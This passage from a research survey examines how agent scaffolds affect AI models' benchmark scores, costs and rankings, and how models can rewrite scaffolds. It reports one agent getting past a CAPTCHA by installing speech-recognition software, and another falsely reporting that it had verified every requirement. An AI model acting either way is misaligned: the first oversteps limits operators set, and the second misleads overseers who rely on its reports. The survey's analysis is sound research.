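| Starace, primary analysis | ReAct loop, two planning designs | 86 harder questions | 3 | 6 to 20 |
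| Li and colleagues | Up to five agents per model | 63 hard command-line tasks | 1 | 6 to 27 |
| Vats and Golev | Three open-source agents | 50 command-line tasks | 1 | 2 to 8 |
| Dan and colleagues | Three coding agents | 642 software tasks | 1 | 1 to 8 |
| Liu and Han | Three coding agents | 445 software repairs | 1 or 2 | 2 to 9 |

The pattern depends largely on which scaffolds each study compared. HAL's gaps come from comparing a specialist scaffold with a generalist one, and Starace compared designs written for research. The small gaps come from widely used coding agents, tested on the kind of task their developers know best. If a scaffold is in daily use, its developers have probably already fixed the defects that lower scores by tens of points on ordinary repairs.

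How well researchers connect a scaffold to the benchmark can matter even more. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold's score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% when a complete adapter replaced a bare-bones one. A low score may therefore mean that the agent did the work but the benchmark never received a usable answer. Wang and colleagues saw a milder form of this in their medical tests. On questions that every scaffold answered, average scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points, while the share of questions that got any answer differed by as much as 54 points. The environment can also fail. On three of HAL's benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed.

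The effect of a scaffold also depends on the task. Hu and colleagues tested ten open-weight models from two families with mini-SWE-agent and with OpenCode, a more complex scaffold. OpenCode mainly helped weaker models on software repairs and stronger models on more open-ended jobs, such as writing a whole program. In the medical tests, scaffolds and their pairings with models explained 40% of the variance when agents had to search long patient histories, compared with about a quarter on average. A benchmark of familiar repairs will therefore tend to understate how much scaffolds matter for other work.

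Finally, many of the studies rely on single runs of a few dozen tasks. Chance makes the gap between the best and worst of several scaffolds larger on average, and people are more likely to quote the biggest gap in a paper than a typical one. These two effects can explain a reported gain of 3 points, and perhaps one of 10, but not a gap of 27 or 34.

### Cost

Scaffolds often differ more in cost than in pass rate, though this too depends on the model. In Liu and Han's experiments on the hard tasks, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. Over two runs, GLM-5.3-Flash passed 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 of 90 in OpenCode, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

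A light scaffold can still use more tokens if the model takes more steps in it. mini-SWE-agent had by far the smallest preamble of the three scaffolds, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in it, compared with 104 in Claude Code. The longer history made mini-SWE-agent use the most tokens.

Spending more doesn't reliably raise the score. Li and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra solved 60% of the Terminal-Bench 4 tasks in Pi for $4.66 per task, and 52% in DeepSeek's own scaffold for $19.94. Claude Opus 5 solved 30% in Pi for $20.28 per task. On HAL's software tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in one scaffold for a total of $506, or about $15 per solved task, and 34% in another for $128, or about $7.50 per solved task. GPT-5, by contrast, cost less per solved task in the better scaffold, at about $7 compared with $10 in the worse one. HAL's figures don't include the discount for cached input,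 so the actual bills would be lower.

The largest difference in token use in these studies is probably an overestimate. Vats and Golev found that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, roughly 1.15 million against 28,000 with the model Qwen 3.6 Plus. But Goose's count averages only about 750 tokens per turn. Even mini-SWE-agent's very short instructions take up 800, and each turn normally sends the earlier history again. Goose's counter therefore probably leaves out most of the repeated input, and Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as a likely factor. OpenCode and OpenHands, whose totals both include cached input, differed by a factor of 1.4 with one model and 1.8 with the other. Dan and colleagues found similarly modest differences. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, while GLM-5.3 used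 about 3.6 million in every scaffold.

Differences in cost between agents can also come partly from the model. Kapoor and colleagues describe two agents that cost $171 and $1,577 on a web-browsing benchmark but differed by only two points in accuracy. The cheaper agent used GPT-5 and the other used Claude Sonnet 4, so the scaffold doesn't account for the whole ninefold difference in cost.

### Do scaffolds matter more than models?

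Gundlach and colleagues analysed HAL's data and concluded that scaffolds explain more of the variation in price-performance than models do. They converted each accuracy p to ln(p/(1 − p)), because a gain of one point is often harder near 100%. On this scale, going from 94% to 95% counts about five times as much as going from 50% to 51%. They then predicted the converted score from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost, which together explained about 52% of its variation. Adding the scaffold as a predictor improved the prediction more than adding the model did. In the most extreme cases, a specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy as the generalist one for about a hundredth of the cost.

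The result depends heavily on the baseline. Most of the scaffolds were built for one benchmark, and the main comparison is with HAL's generalist scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python. With a stronger generalist scaffold, the measured effect of scaffolds would be smaller. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results are relative to this baseline, and that the specialized scaffolds may fit their benchmarks so closely that they would do worse elsewhere.

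The method probably favours scaffolds as well. Most scaffolds appear on a single benchmark, so the equation can fit each one's effect to that benchmark. A model appears on many benchmarks but has the same effect on all of them, so the equation can't account for a model being good at coding and poor at browsing. Holding cost constant also removes some of the difference between models, because stronger models usually cost more.

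Most evidence suggests that the choice of model affects the pass rate more than the choice of scaffold does. Besides the variance shares above, Liu and Han cite the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, where scores spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the same model and 16.8 points across twelve models in the same scaffold. Part of that difference arises because a range tends to grow with the number of things compared. Gundlach and colleagues' finding is more useful to a buyer with a fixed budget and a free choice of scaffold, since an unsuitable scaffold can waste most of the money.

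### Rankings of models

When models' scores are far apart, changing the scaffold usually doesn't change their ranking. The four models that Liu and Han ran on the larger set of tasks ranked in the same order in all three scaffolds, with Claude Opus 5.5 first and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B last. In Dan and colleagues' table, Inkling is last in every scaffold, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, whose scores are within two points of each other, swap places in Pi.

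Gundlach and colleagues found that the models' ranking changed little on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but substantially on most of HAL's other benchmarks. Some of this change must be due to chance. With 50 tasks and one run, two equally good models can easily score several points apart, and a few points can move a model several places in a ranking of 18.

The shift that Li and colleagues measured between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra is too large for that explanation. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude led by 8 points in OpenHands and trailed by 30 in Pi. The 8-point lead is only five tasks and could be luck, so Claude may not be the better model in OpenHands. But the gap moved by 38 points, and both models contributed. Claude scored highest in OpenHands and lowest in Pi, while GPT did the opposite.

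## Why does the same scaffold help one model and hurt another?

One of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra does better in OpenHands and the other does better in Pi, which suggests that some models and scaffolds work well together and others don't. Experiments support four causes: the form in which a scaffold presents actions, what it keeps in the context window, settings that conflict with a model's usual behavior, and the scaffold in which developers trained the model.

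Random variation between runs can also look like a difference in fit. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) ran four small open-weight models in five scaffolds on 413 software problems. With a Qwen model, SWE-agent and DeepSeek's scaffold solved almost the same number of problems, but each solved dozens that the other missed. In Liu and Han's reruns, 13% of outcomes changed. At that rate, rerunning the same scaffold would change the outcome of about 54 of the 413 problems, or 27 in each direction.

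### How a scaffold presents actions

The 2024 paper SWE-agent proposed that language models, like people, need interfaces designed for them. A person can skim a 3,000-line file, but a model has to process every line the scaffold prints. Rodionov credits SWE-agent with showing that the commands and feedback for finding, editing and running code can noticeably affect performance. At the time, agents did better with SWE-agent's special file tools than with a plain shell.

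Special tools change what an agent can do in one step as well as how its actions look. Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, separated the two by offering models identical actions in two forms. In a game about science experiments, an agent could go to the greenhouse with an MCP tool call:

```
{"name": "scienceworld__go_to",
 "arguments": {"destination": "greenhouse"}}
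```

or with a typed command:

```
bench scienceworld go-to --destination 'greenhouse'
```

The MCP and command forms went through the same checks and ran the same code. Six models attempted 134 household chores, 100 shopping tasks and 100 science tasks in each form. The table lists the MCP score first and the command score second.

| Model | Household | Shopping | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 41.8 / 44.8 | 64.1 / 58.3 | 37.9 / 41.0 |
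| Qwen3-8B | 35.1 / 44.8 | 56.8 / 59.5 | 53.0 / 46.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1 / 56.7 | 64.4 / 59.5 | 35.1 / 39.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.4 / 73.9 | 65.7 / 61.6 | 60.7 / 61.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 67.2 / 56.7 | 83.3 / 84.5 | 54.0 / 51.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 95.5 / 99.3 | 83.5 / 83.0 | 75.3 / 77.5 |

Qwen3-14B did far worse with MCP than with commands on household chores, but slightly better with MCP on shopping. Its 37-point gap on chores is an outlier, since the next largest gap in the table is under 11 points and 15 of the 18 are under 7. With so few tasks, many of those smaller gaps could be chance. Commands did better in ten comparisons and MCP in eight, so neither form is better in general. Most of the models are also small. The scores of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the six, never differed by more than 4 points between the two forms.

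On household chores, Qwen3-14B wrote faulty calls equally often with MCP and with commands (22.6% of attempts). MCP had a larger effect on which actions the model chose. On the shopping tasks, for instance, it clicked more and searched less with MCP. Across all six models, 94.3% of paired runs diverged, usually near the start and mostly because the model picked a different action. After that, the agent saw different results and worked from a different history. A trivial rewording of the instructions might also make many runs diverge, so this percentage doesn't show that MCP and commands differ in some special way.

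Errors in writing the action sometimes matter too. In one shopping run, the model put a search for "men's dress shirts" inside single quotation marks, so the apostrophe ended the quotation early and the command failed. The model corrected the error, but the run then took a different course and reached its step limit without a purchase. The MCP run for the same task didn't have this problem and succeeded.

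To separate the effects of different parts of an interface, Shi and colleagues took 338 moments from the runs and varied how the scaffold described the actions, what answer format it required and how it reported results. Requiring commands instead of MCP calls raised Qwen3-32B's share of unusable answers on household chores from about 1% to almost 90%, however the scaffold described the actions. In full runs with commands, only 5.7% of this model's attempts failed, so the test probably exaggerates the problem, either because of the moments selected or because its sampling was more random.

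As further evidence, a repair aimed only at the answer format raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's scores on all three benchmarks with both interfaces, by 0.8 to 9.0 points. After certain errors, the model first stated its intended action in a neutral form, then had to express exactly that action in the required format.

### MCP or the command line?

Simon Willison (2025) argued in *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP* that coding agents can use command-line programs for almost everything they could do with MCP. GitHub's MCP server alone used tens of thousands of tokens for its tool definitions. A command-line program needs almost no description in advance, because the model can run it with `--help` to read the instructions when needed. Tool search has since given MCP a similar advantage.

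Familiarity is an argument for shell commands, as it is for code mode, because training data contain decades of manuals and questions about the shell. If familiarity matters, small models should benefit most from commands. The small Qwen models that Shi and colleagues tested did not show this pattern, but the commands were invented for the study, so the models could not have learned them in training as they learned `git`.

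Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, tested real commands against GitHub's official MCP server, which has 44 tools. The agent had to find an issue in a private repository, create a branch, apply and commit a supplied change, open a pull request and count the files in a folder. The researchers inspected the repository after each run instead of relying on the agent's report. They used seven scaffolds and five models, though not in every combination.

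The cost comparison between MCP and the command line was inconclusive, with MCP costing from 0.43 to 29 times as much across 13 pairs of runs. The scaffold made a more consistent difference. Even when no scaffold used MCP, the other five cost 5 to 28 times as much as Pi and Tau, two minimal scaffolds without MCP support. A local 27-billion-parameter model completed the task in every scaffold, but the most expensive scaffold cost 139 times as much as the least expensive. These ratios probably overstate the difference in actual bills, because the researchers priced cached input at the full rate. Most of the evidence also comes from single runs of a single task.

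Failures were equally common with both interfaces but cost more with MCP. Failed runs accounted for 12.9% of spending with MCP and 2.2% with the command line. The MCP figure was initially above 40% because of a setup error in which one scaffold sent GitHub the name of a credential instead of its value. GitHub refused every call, but the run looked like an ordinary partial failure. Agents also often ignored the interface they were supposed to use. Unless researchers check which tools the agent called, a comparison may measure a mixture of both interfaces.

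In January, Willison (2026) quoted a developer who reported that cheap models could reliably use a command-line program for jobs where only expensive models could use the underlying web interface. This supports the idea that a good interface helps weak models more, but it is not evidence about MCP. In June, Willison (2026) quoted a commenter, Sean Lynch, who saw MCP's real value in keeping the login process out of the agent's context window. That benefit would not appear in a comparison of scores or token costs.

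### What stays in the context window

A model that takes many steps or writes long answers fills its context window sooner, so it depends more on how the scaffold handles a full one. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of a coding scaffold called Yuj. The basic version kept the whole conversation and stopped when it no longer fitted. The other version made three changes:

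- Once the conversation filled half the window, it shortened old tool results. The newest four stayed complete. Older ones kept only their beginning and end, and the permitted length halved as their age doubled.
- If the model repeated a failing command or kept rereading files without editing anything, the scaffold told it to try something else.
- Fixed rules corrected the form of test commands, blocked forbidden commands and trimmed long setup output.

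None of these changes needed an extra model call. In one run, a 26,684-character search result shrank to 512 characters in the model's context, while the full result stayed in the saved record.

Lewis ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the same 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with three window sizes.

| Context window (tokens) | Solved, basic version | Solved, modified version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
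| 20,480 | 43 | 72 | +17.2 points |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 | +6.5 points |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 | −0.6 points |

The changes helped a lot in the smallest window and made no detectable difference in the largest, where almost no run came close to the limit. The pattern was the same on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 316 software problems, where the number solved rose from 31 to 72 in a small window and fell from 101 to 99 in a large one. FeatureBench was a partial exception. Even in the largest window, the modified version passed an average of 30.7% of the required tests, compared with 23.9% for the unmodified version, but each version completed only 5 of the 183 tasks.

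With the smallest window, the basic version often ran out of space while the model was still reading code. The modified version let the model continue, and it made about twice as many calls in total. Lewis's result therefore reflects both better use of space and more work, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the three changes. The basic version is also a weak baseline, since Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode all compact their history instead of stopping.

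The same modifications helped some models more than others. In the smallest window, they raised the number of solved tasks from 22 to 53 for Devstral, from 32 to 54 for Qwen3.8 and from 16 to 25 for Nemotron, though Nemotron's gain could be due to chance.

Context management can still matter with a moderately large window if the model uses a lot of text. Liu and Han tested Qwen3.8-27B with a 131,000-token window on 45 hard tasks. The model overflowed the window in 11 of 45 attempts in mini-SWE-agent, which doesn't compact its history, and in at most one attempt in each of the other scaffolds. The effect on the score was probably small, because the other scaffolds also failed most of those tasks. With the largest windows, compaction is rare. Li and colleagues saw it in only 1 of 63 command-line tasks when they ran Kimi K3 in openJiuwen, a scaffold they assembled from an open-source framework.

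### Settings that clash with a model's habits

OpenCode trailed the other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, and Liu and Han traced at least part of this gap to OpenCode's limit of 32,000 tokens per response. Qwen3.8-27B writes out its reasoning before it acts, and Willison complained in the title of an August 2026 post that it "defaults to wildly overthinking things". A long response could therefore reach the limit before the model had written its next tool call. Claude Code reached its own limit in 52 attempts, but it prompted the model to continue, and only one of those attempts ended there. OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue, so 34 attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed.

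To test this explanation, Liu and Han took 73 tasks where OpenCode had previously reached the limit and ran them twice with the old limit and twice with a higher one. The agent passed 86 of 146 attempts with the old limit and 99 with the higher one, an improvement just short of statistical significance (p = 0.076). That is six or seven more tasks per run, only part of the 35 to 41 by which OpenCode had trailed. Truncation is still the most likely cause they found, and raising the limit differs slightly from letting the model continue. Liu and Han ruled out a shorter time limit as the cause, because no OpenCode run on these tasks reached it.

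Li and colleagues found similar clashes by comparing runs of the same model on the same task. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action several times. This rule ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 was repeating an edit command without a required argument. Only one of the 55 earned any points. Kimi K3 did not make this mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

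Pi puts no time limit on shell commands, which caused Kimi a different problem. One task was to move a text box in an image. Kimi wrote a script for the image editor GIMP but left out the command to quit, so GIMP waited for more input. In Pi, the command never returned, and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline with no image. Kimi made the same mistake in openJiuwen, but there the scaffold stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then noticed that the quit command was missing, checked that GIMP had already written the image and passed after 11 minutes in total. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on 56% to 67% of its shell commands in Pi, which helps explain why Pi's minimal design suited it.

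These differences probably contributed to Kimi scoring highest in openJiuwen on all three of the study's benchmarks, 6 to 11 points above its score in the next best scaffold. Connection errors at the model's provider interrupted 25 of Kimi's 62 command-line runs in Pi, so Pi's design doesn't account for all of Kimi's low score there.

Other failures depend less on the model. Vats and Golev found that each scaffold tended to fail in the same ways with both models they tested. A scaffold also can't fix every weakness with a prompt. openJiuwen prompts the model to check all the requirements before it finishes, and Kimi received this prompt on 54 of the 63 command-line tasks. The prompt didn't decide the outcome in any of the paired runs that Li and colleagues examined. Kimi failed 45 of these tasks, and in 35 of them it ended by reporting that it had verified every requirement. It had designed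 the checks itself, and repeating a faulty check gave the same wrong answer.

### Training inside one scaffold

Developers can train a model to work well in a particular scaffold by running reinforcement learning inside it. Suppose the model attempts a task eight times and passes twice, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The average reward is 0.25, so each pass is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. Training then makes the text of the passing attempts more likely and the text of the failed attempts less likely. This text includes tool names, argument formats, the order of steps and responses to error messages, so the model learns the scaffold's conventions along with the task.

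*Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made this possible without changes to the scaffold. Its software sits between the scaffold and the model being trained. It forwards each request to the model, records the exact tokens and their probabilities, and returns the answer in the format the scaffold expects. Training changes the probabilities of only the tokens the model wrote, and uses the instructions and tool results as context. The method works even with closed-source scaffolds such as Claude Code.

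Training Qwen3.5-4B this way raised its score on SWE-bench Verified by 22.6 points in Codex, 6.2 in Pi, 4.8 in Claude Code and 0.6 in Qwen Code. Qwen Code comes from the model's own developer, so the model probably already knew its conventions. Codex was probably the least familiar of the four. Such a large gain may come mostly from learning to use the tools correctly rather than from becoming a better programmer.

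The opposite problem appears when a trained model is run in a new scaffold. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested four models that other developers had trained to imitate records of agents. Most public collections of such records come from OpenHands. This table compares one of the models, from Nebius, with the model it was based on.

| Scaffold | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
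|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 25.2% | 49.7% | 24.5 |
| Claude Code | 26.8% | 46.0% | 19.2 |
| OpenCode | 27.6% | 35.8% | 8.2 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 14.0% | 20.4% | 6.4 |

The trained model scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, but it still beat the original model in every scaffold, so some of what it learned was general. Most of the benefit carried over to Claude Code. The training doesn't explain the whole 29-point drop, because the original model also scored 11 points lower in mini-SWE-agent. Differences in setup may contribute as well, since the OpenHands figures come from earlier reports and the others from new runs.

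Another model, SWE-Lego, dropped 44 points to 8.4% when it moved from OpenHands to OpenCode. The untrained model scored 18.4% in OpenCode. OpenCode could not read the tool-call format SWE-Lego had learned, so most of the model's attempts contained no usable action. A translation layer might fix such a failure without retraining.

Thangarajah and colleagues attribute much of the remaining loss to planning habits, such as how an agent divides up a task and when it stops exploring and starts editing. Their first test offers only modest support for this. Asking two of the trained models to write a plan before acting raised their scores by about 2 points in both Claude Code and OpenCode, far less than the 14 points the Nebius model had lost in OpenCode. Plans from a stronger model helped more, but they can also contain part of the solution.

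The evidence is mixed on whether training in several scaffolds makes a model less dependent on any one of them. A model trained on records in many formats scored about 50% in both OpenHands and Claude Code, but only 26.2% in OpenCode and 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports better results from systematically varying the parts of a scaffold during reinforcement learning. The trained models improved in combinations of parts they had not seen and in outside scaffolds, where they beat models trained in a single complex scaffold. Systematic variation may work better than a loose mixture of records, or reinforcement learning may transfer better than imitation, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

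The leading models do not consistently do better in their own developers' scaffolds. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 did best in Claude Code on two benchmarks, by 1 and 3.5 points, but scored 8 points higher in OpenHands on the third. GPT-6 Astra always scored 2 to 5 points lower in Codex than in its best scaffold. Liu and Han found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of 45 hard tasks in DeepSeek's own scaffold and 19 to 23 in the others.

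### Do stronger models need scaffolds less?

A stronger model might recover from a confusing error message, set its own time limits and plan without help from the scaffold. Several results fit this. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks in all three scaffolds. Claude Opus 5 solved 35 or 36 in Claude Code, and its result stayed within one task of this when Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools, removed the shell or used a year-old release. Yao and colleagues tested eight models and also concluded that weaker models are more sensitive to the scaffold.

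The harder command-line tasks that Li and colleagues used show no such trend. The table gives each model's lowest and highest pass rates across the scaffolds they tested.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30% | 57% | 27 |
| GLM-5.3 | 32% | 43% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 11% | 29% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3% | 10% | 6 |

Claude Opus 5, one of the two strongest models, has the largest gap, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the weakest, has the smallest. DeepSeek V4 Pro fails nearly every task, which leaves little room for a scaffold to matter. There is also little room when a strong model solves nearly every task in an old benchmark. A scaffold probably matters most for tasks at the edge of a model's ability. As models improve, they need less help with familiar work, but they also attempt harder work, where a scaffold can again make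 a difference. The study by Hu and colleagues fits this explanation, because the more complex scaffold mainly helped weaker models on software repairs and stronger ones on open-ended jobs.

A small intervention can still change what a strong model does. On one web task, GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA. In three scaffolds, it stopped and asked the user to solve it. Two of those scaffolds ended the run there. The third, openJiuwen, sent a standard message telling the model to continue, and the model then installed speech recognition software, solved the audio version and completed the task. openJiuwen scored higher as a result, but many operators would not want a model to do this.

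Rodionov tested whether a strong model still benefits from procedures that a developer supplies. He compared a general-purpose agent with one designed for the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. The specialised agent's instructions and control code organised the work by level and attempt and managed restarts, but gave it no extra information about the rules or solutions. The specialised agent scored higher, even with GPT-5.6 Sol as the model.

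Rodionov then moved a single decision from the model to a script, which restarted the game after a defeat. This closed between 34% and 60% of the gap. The general agent already had the restart rule in its instructions but had not used it well enough. The scaffold may also have helped by leading the model to do more computation, which the experiment did not control for.

A second experiment gave agents seven practice labyrinths before a scored one. Practice lowered GPT-5.5's scores in every setting. It helped GPT-5.6 Sol at one level of reasoning effort and had small, mixed effects at a higher level. GPT-5.6 Sol, the newer model, was therefore better at learning from its own experience, although it still gained from a script that restarted the game.

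## Can a better scaffold make an already released model more capable?

A developer tests a new model with the scaffolds available at the time. After the release, other people can connect it to better tools, and it may then do things it failed to do in the tests. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that far more people can do this than can train a leading model. They put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million, while the improvements they reviewed typically needed less than 1% of a model's original training compute. They suggested that developers leave a safety margin for such gains.

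Later experiments confirm that replacing a basic scaffold can raise a fixed model's score considerably. Gains over a good scaffold are much smaller, and some gains disappear on new tasks.

### Compute-equivalent gain

To compare improvements across benchmarks, Davidson and colleagues converted each one into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C reaches some score with the improvement, and a model without it would need compute C′ to reach that score, the gain is

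C′/C.

For example, Toolformer beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, and GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was at least 20. Most of the techniques in the review, which include fine-tuning and better data as well as scaffolds, had a gain above 5. The clearest scaffold example is LATS, an agent that had a gain above 10 on short programming problems but used about 80 times as much compute per problem as a plain model. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in the individual estimates.

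The result also depends on how quickly scores rise with training compute. Suppose a scaffold adds 7 points. If ten times the compute adds 10 points, the scaffold is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(7/10), or about 5. If ten times the compute adds 20 points, the same scaffold is equivalent to multiplying it by 10^(7/20), or about 2.2.

In a more recent study, Gundlach and colleagues found that changing the scaffold cut costs by up to about a hundredfold at equal accuracy. The price of a given level of performance usually falls about tenfold a year, so by this measure the best change of scaffold was equivalent to roughly two years of model progress. It isn't possible to tell from their data whether scaffolds themselves have improved over time.

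*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo et al., 2026) compared improved scaffolds with larger models. On LawBench, a test of predicting criminal charges, GPT-OSS-20B with an improved scaffold beat the six times larger GPT-OSS-120B by 16 points when each had one attempt per task. With 11 attempts the larger model was ahead, and with 64 it had solved 60% of the tasks at least once, compared with 56% for the smaller model. The smaller model had already solved 53% within 64 attempts in its original scaffold, so the new scaffold mostly made it succeed more often on tasks it could already solve.

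A scaffold can also let a model solve new tasks by giving it information it previously lacked. One question in the same study required the name of the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold used the question as its second search query and never found the right page in 128 attempts. The improved one searched for a name from the first results, found the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. But on that benchmark's hard questions, the improved scaffolds solved only 71% to 73% at least once, compared with 71% for the original and 78% for a larger model.

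### How a model rewrites a scaffold

Developers usually improve a scaffold by reading records of failed runs and editing the code. A model can do this work too. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, set up such a search for GPT-5.4 on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. The first scaffold had a shell and no other tools. Each round went as follows:

1. The agent attempted every task at least twice.
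2. A second agent read the records and reported why each task had succeeded or failed.
3. A third agent edited the scaffold's files, including its instructions, tools and memory. For each edit, it recorded the evidence, the suspected cause and the tasks it expected to fix or break.
4. The next round tested these predictions, and the software undid edits that had not worked.

At the end, the search kept the highest-scoring version. All three agents used GPT-5.4. The editing agent could not change the tests, the model or the amount of reasoning. Changing any of these would have been an easy way to raise the score.

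Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the pass rate from 69.7% to 77.0%, or six to seven more tasks. Codex scored 71.9%. Lin and colleagues then tested parts of the final scaffold by adding them to the original scaffold one at a time. The memory, which held 12 lessons about tricky cases, raised the score by 5.6 points. The new tools raised it by 3.3 points, and code that forced a final check raised it by 2.2. The new instructions lowered it by 2.3. The smaller differences could be due to chance, because scores vary between runs.

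The editing agent was better at predicting which tasks its edits would fix than which they would break. Its edits fixed about 34% of the tasks it expected them to fix, compared with 6.5% for random guesses. It predicted only 11% of the tasks that its edits broke, about twice the rate of random guessing.

### Gains on new tasks and other models

The 7.3-point gain probably overstates the general improvement, because Lin and colleagues chose the best version using the same tasks on which they reported the score. On SWE-bench Verified, which was not used in the search, the new scaffold scored 75.6% and the old one 75.2%, a difference of two tasks in 500, though the new one used 12% fewer tokens. With other models and reasoning settings, the new scaffold raised scores by 2.3 to 10.1 points, but these tests used the same 89 tasks as the search. A lesson that fits one of those tasks can help any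 model that attempts it, so these gains don't rule out overfitting.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method on tasks that were not used in the search. It used 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 for the search, 10 to choose a version and 34 for the final test. The average pass rate across three models was 63.2% both before and after the search. The search was weaker than that of Lin and colleagues, with fewer rounds and no agent to gather ideas from public sources. Also, 34 tasks are too few to rule out a gain of a few points. Still, the result suggests much of the original improvement was specific to the tasks used to find it.

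Wang and colleagues also compared the search with trying each task five times and letting the model pick the best attempt. Without access to the benchmark's tests, the five attempts raised the average from 68.2% to 72.3%, while the search lowered it to 67.4%. A good scaffold would still have a cost advantage, because a developer pays for the search once but pays for the extra attempts on every new task.

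*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, August 2026), a benchmark that tests how well models improve scaffolds, reported much better results. Nine models each had up to 20 rounds to improve a basic scaffold for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They could test their changes on 160 tasks, and the final score came from 448 others. GPT-5.6 Sol made the largest improvement, raising the score from 29.7 to 46.3, which is close to the 47.5 scored with a set of scaffolds built by people.

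| Study | Model doing the tasks | Tasks in the final test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Same as in the search | 69.7 | 77.0 |
| Lin and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Same as in the search | 51.7 | 61.8 |
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 500 software repairs | 75.2 | 75.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | Average of three models | 34 new command-line tasks | 63.2 | 63.2 |
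| Huang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 448 new tasks of several kinds | 29.7 | 46.3 |

The last row differs from the others mainly because the first scaffold lacked web search tools. A shell is enough for most command-line tasks that a model can solve at all, but the search tasks in Evo-Bench required finding information on the web. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote tools for searching the web and cleaning up pages, and its score on those tasks rose from 11.7 to 44.5, which accounts for about 13 of the 16.6 points. Office work improved by only 3.2 points. Huang and colleagues had also selected tasks on which the choice of scaffold made a difference, so a typical set would probably show a smaller gain.

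Repeating the search with two other models doing the tasks raised the overall score each time, but one new scaffold lowered GLM-5.2's score on general tasks from 73.4 to 46.9. The searches were cheap compared with training a model. Using GPT-5.6 Sol cost more than $500, but GLM-5.2 achieved a gain of 13.8 points for under $40, not counting the cost of running the test tasks.

The quality of the starting scaffold also explains much of the variation in results in *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), another August benchmark. Five models improved scaffolds of different strengths. The table shows their average gain on hidden tasks, both as a share of the remaining distance to 100% and in percentage points.

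| Benchmark | First scaffold | Score before | Share gained | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Non-working stub | 0% | 30.9% | 30.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | Simple shell loop | 24.1% | 13.2% | 10.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | OpenCode | 38.0% | 1.9% | 1.2 |
| GAIA | Non-working stub | 0% | 31.0% | 31.0 |
| GAIA | OpenCode | 47.5% | 16.3% | 8.6 |
| GAIA | Working research agent | 59.6% | 2.3% | 0.9 |

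Ursekar and colleagues ran the improved scaffolds with models that the search had not used. Excluding GAIA, where the main experiment started from the stub, every scaffold kept only part of its gain. Some gains can also come from extra computation. In one search, Claude Opus 5 raised the number of parallel attempts per question from three to six over the last few versions of the scaffold.

### Reusable skills

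An agent can make smaller improvements to its own scaffold by saving what it has learned as a skill, a set of instructions that may come with working code. If the shop's agent spends an hour working out how to match refunds to bank payments, it can save the resulting script with a short description and a note on when to use it. In later sessions, the model loads the skill only when needed.

Wang and colleagues measured the benefit on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games. The agent could update its notes at any time, and in one version it could also write skills, tools and automatic checks. The score compares how many actions the agent takes with how many a person needs.

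| Agent | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scaffold | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Can save notes | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Can also write skills, tools and checks | 77.5 | 38.2 |
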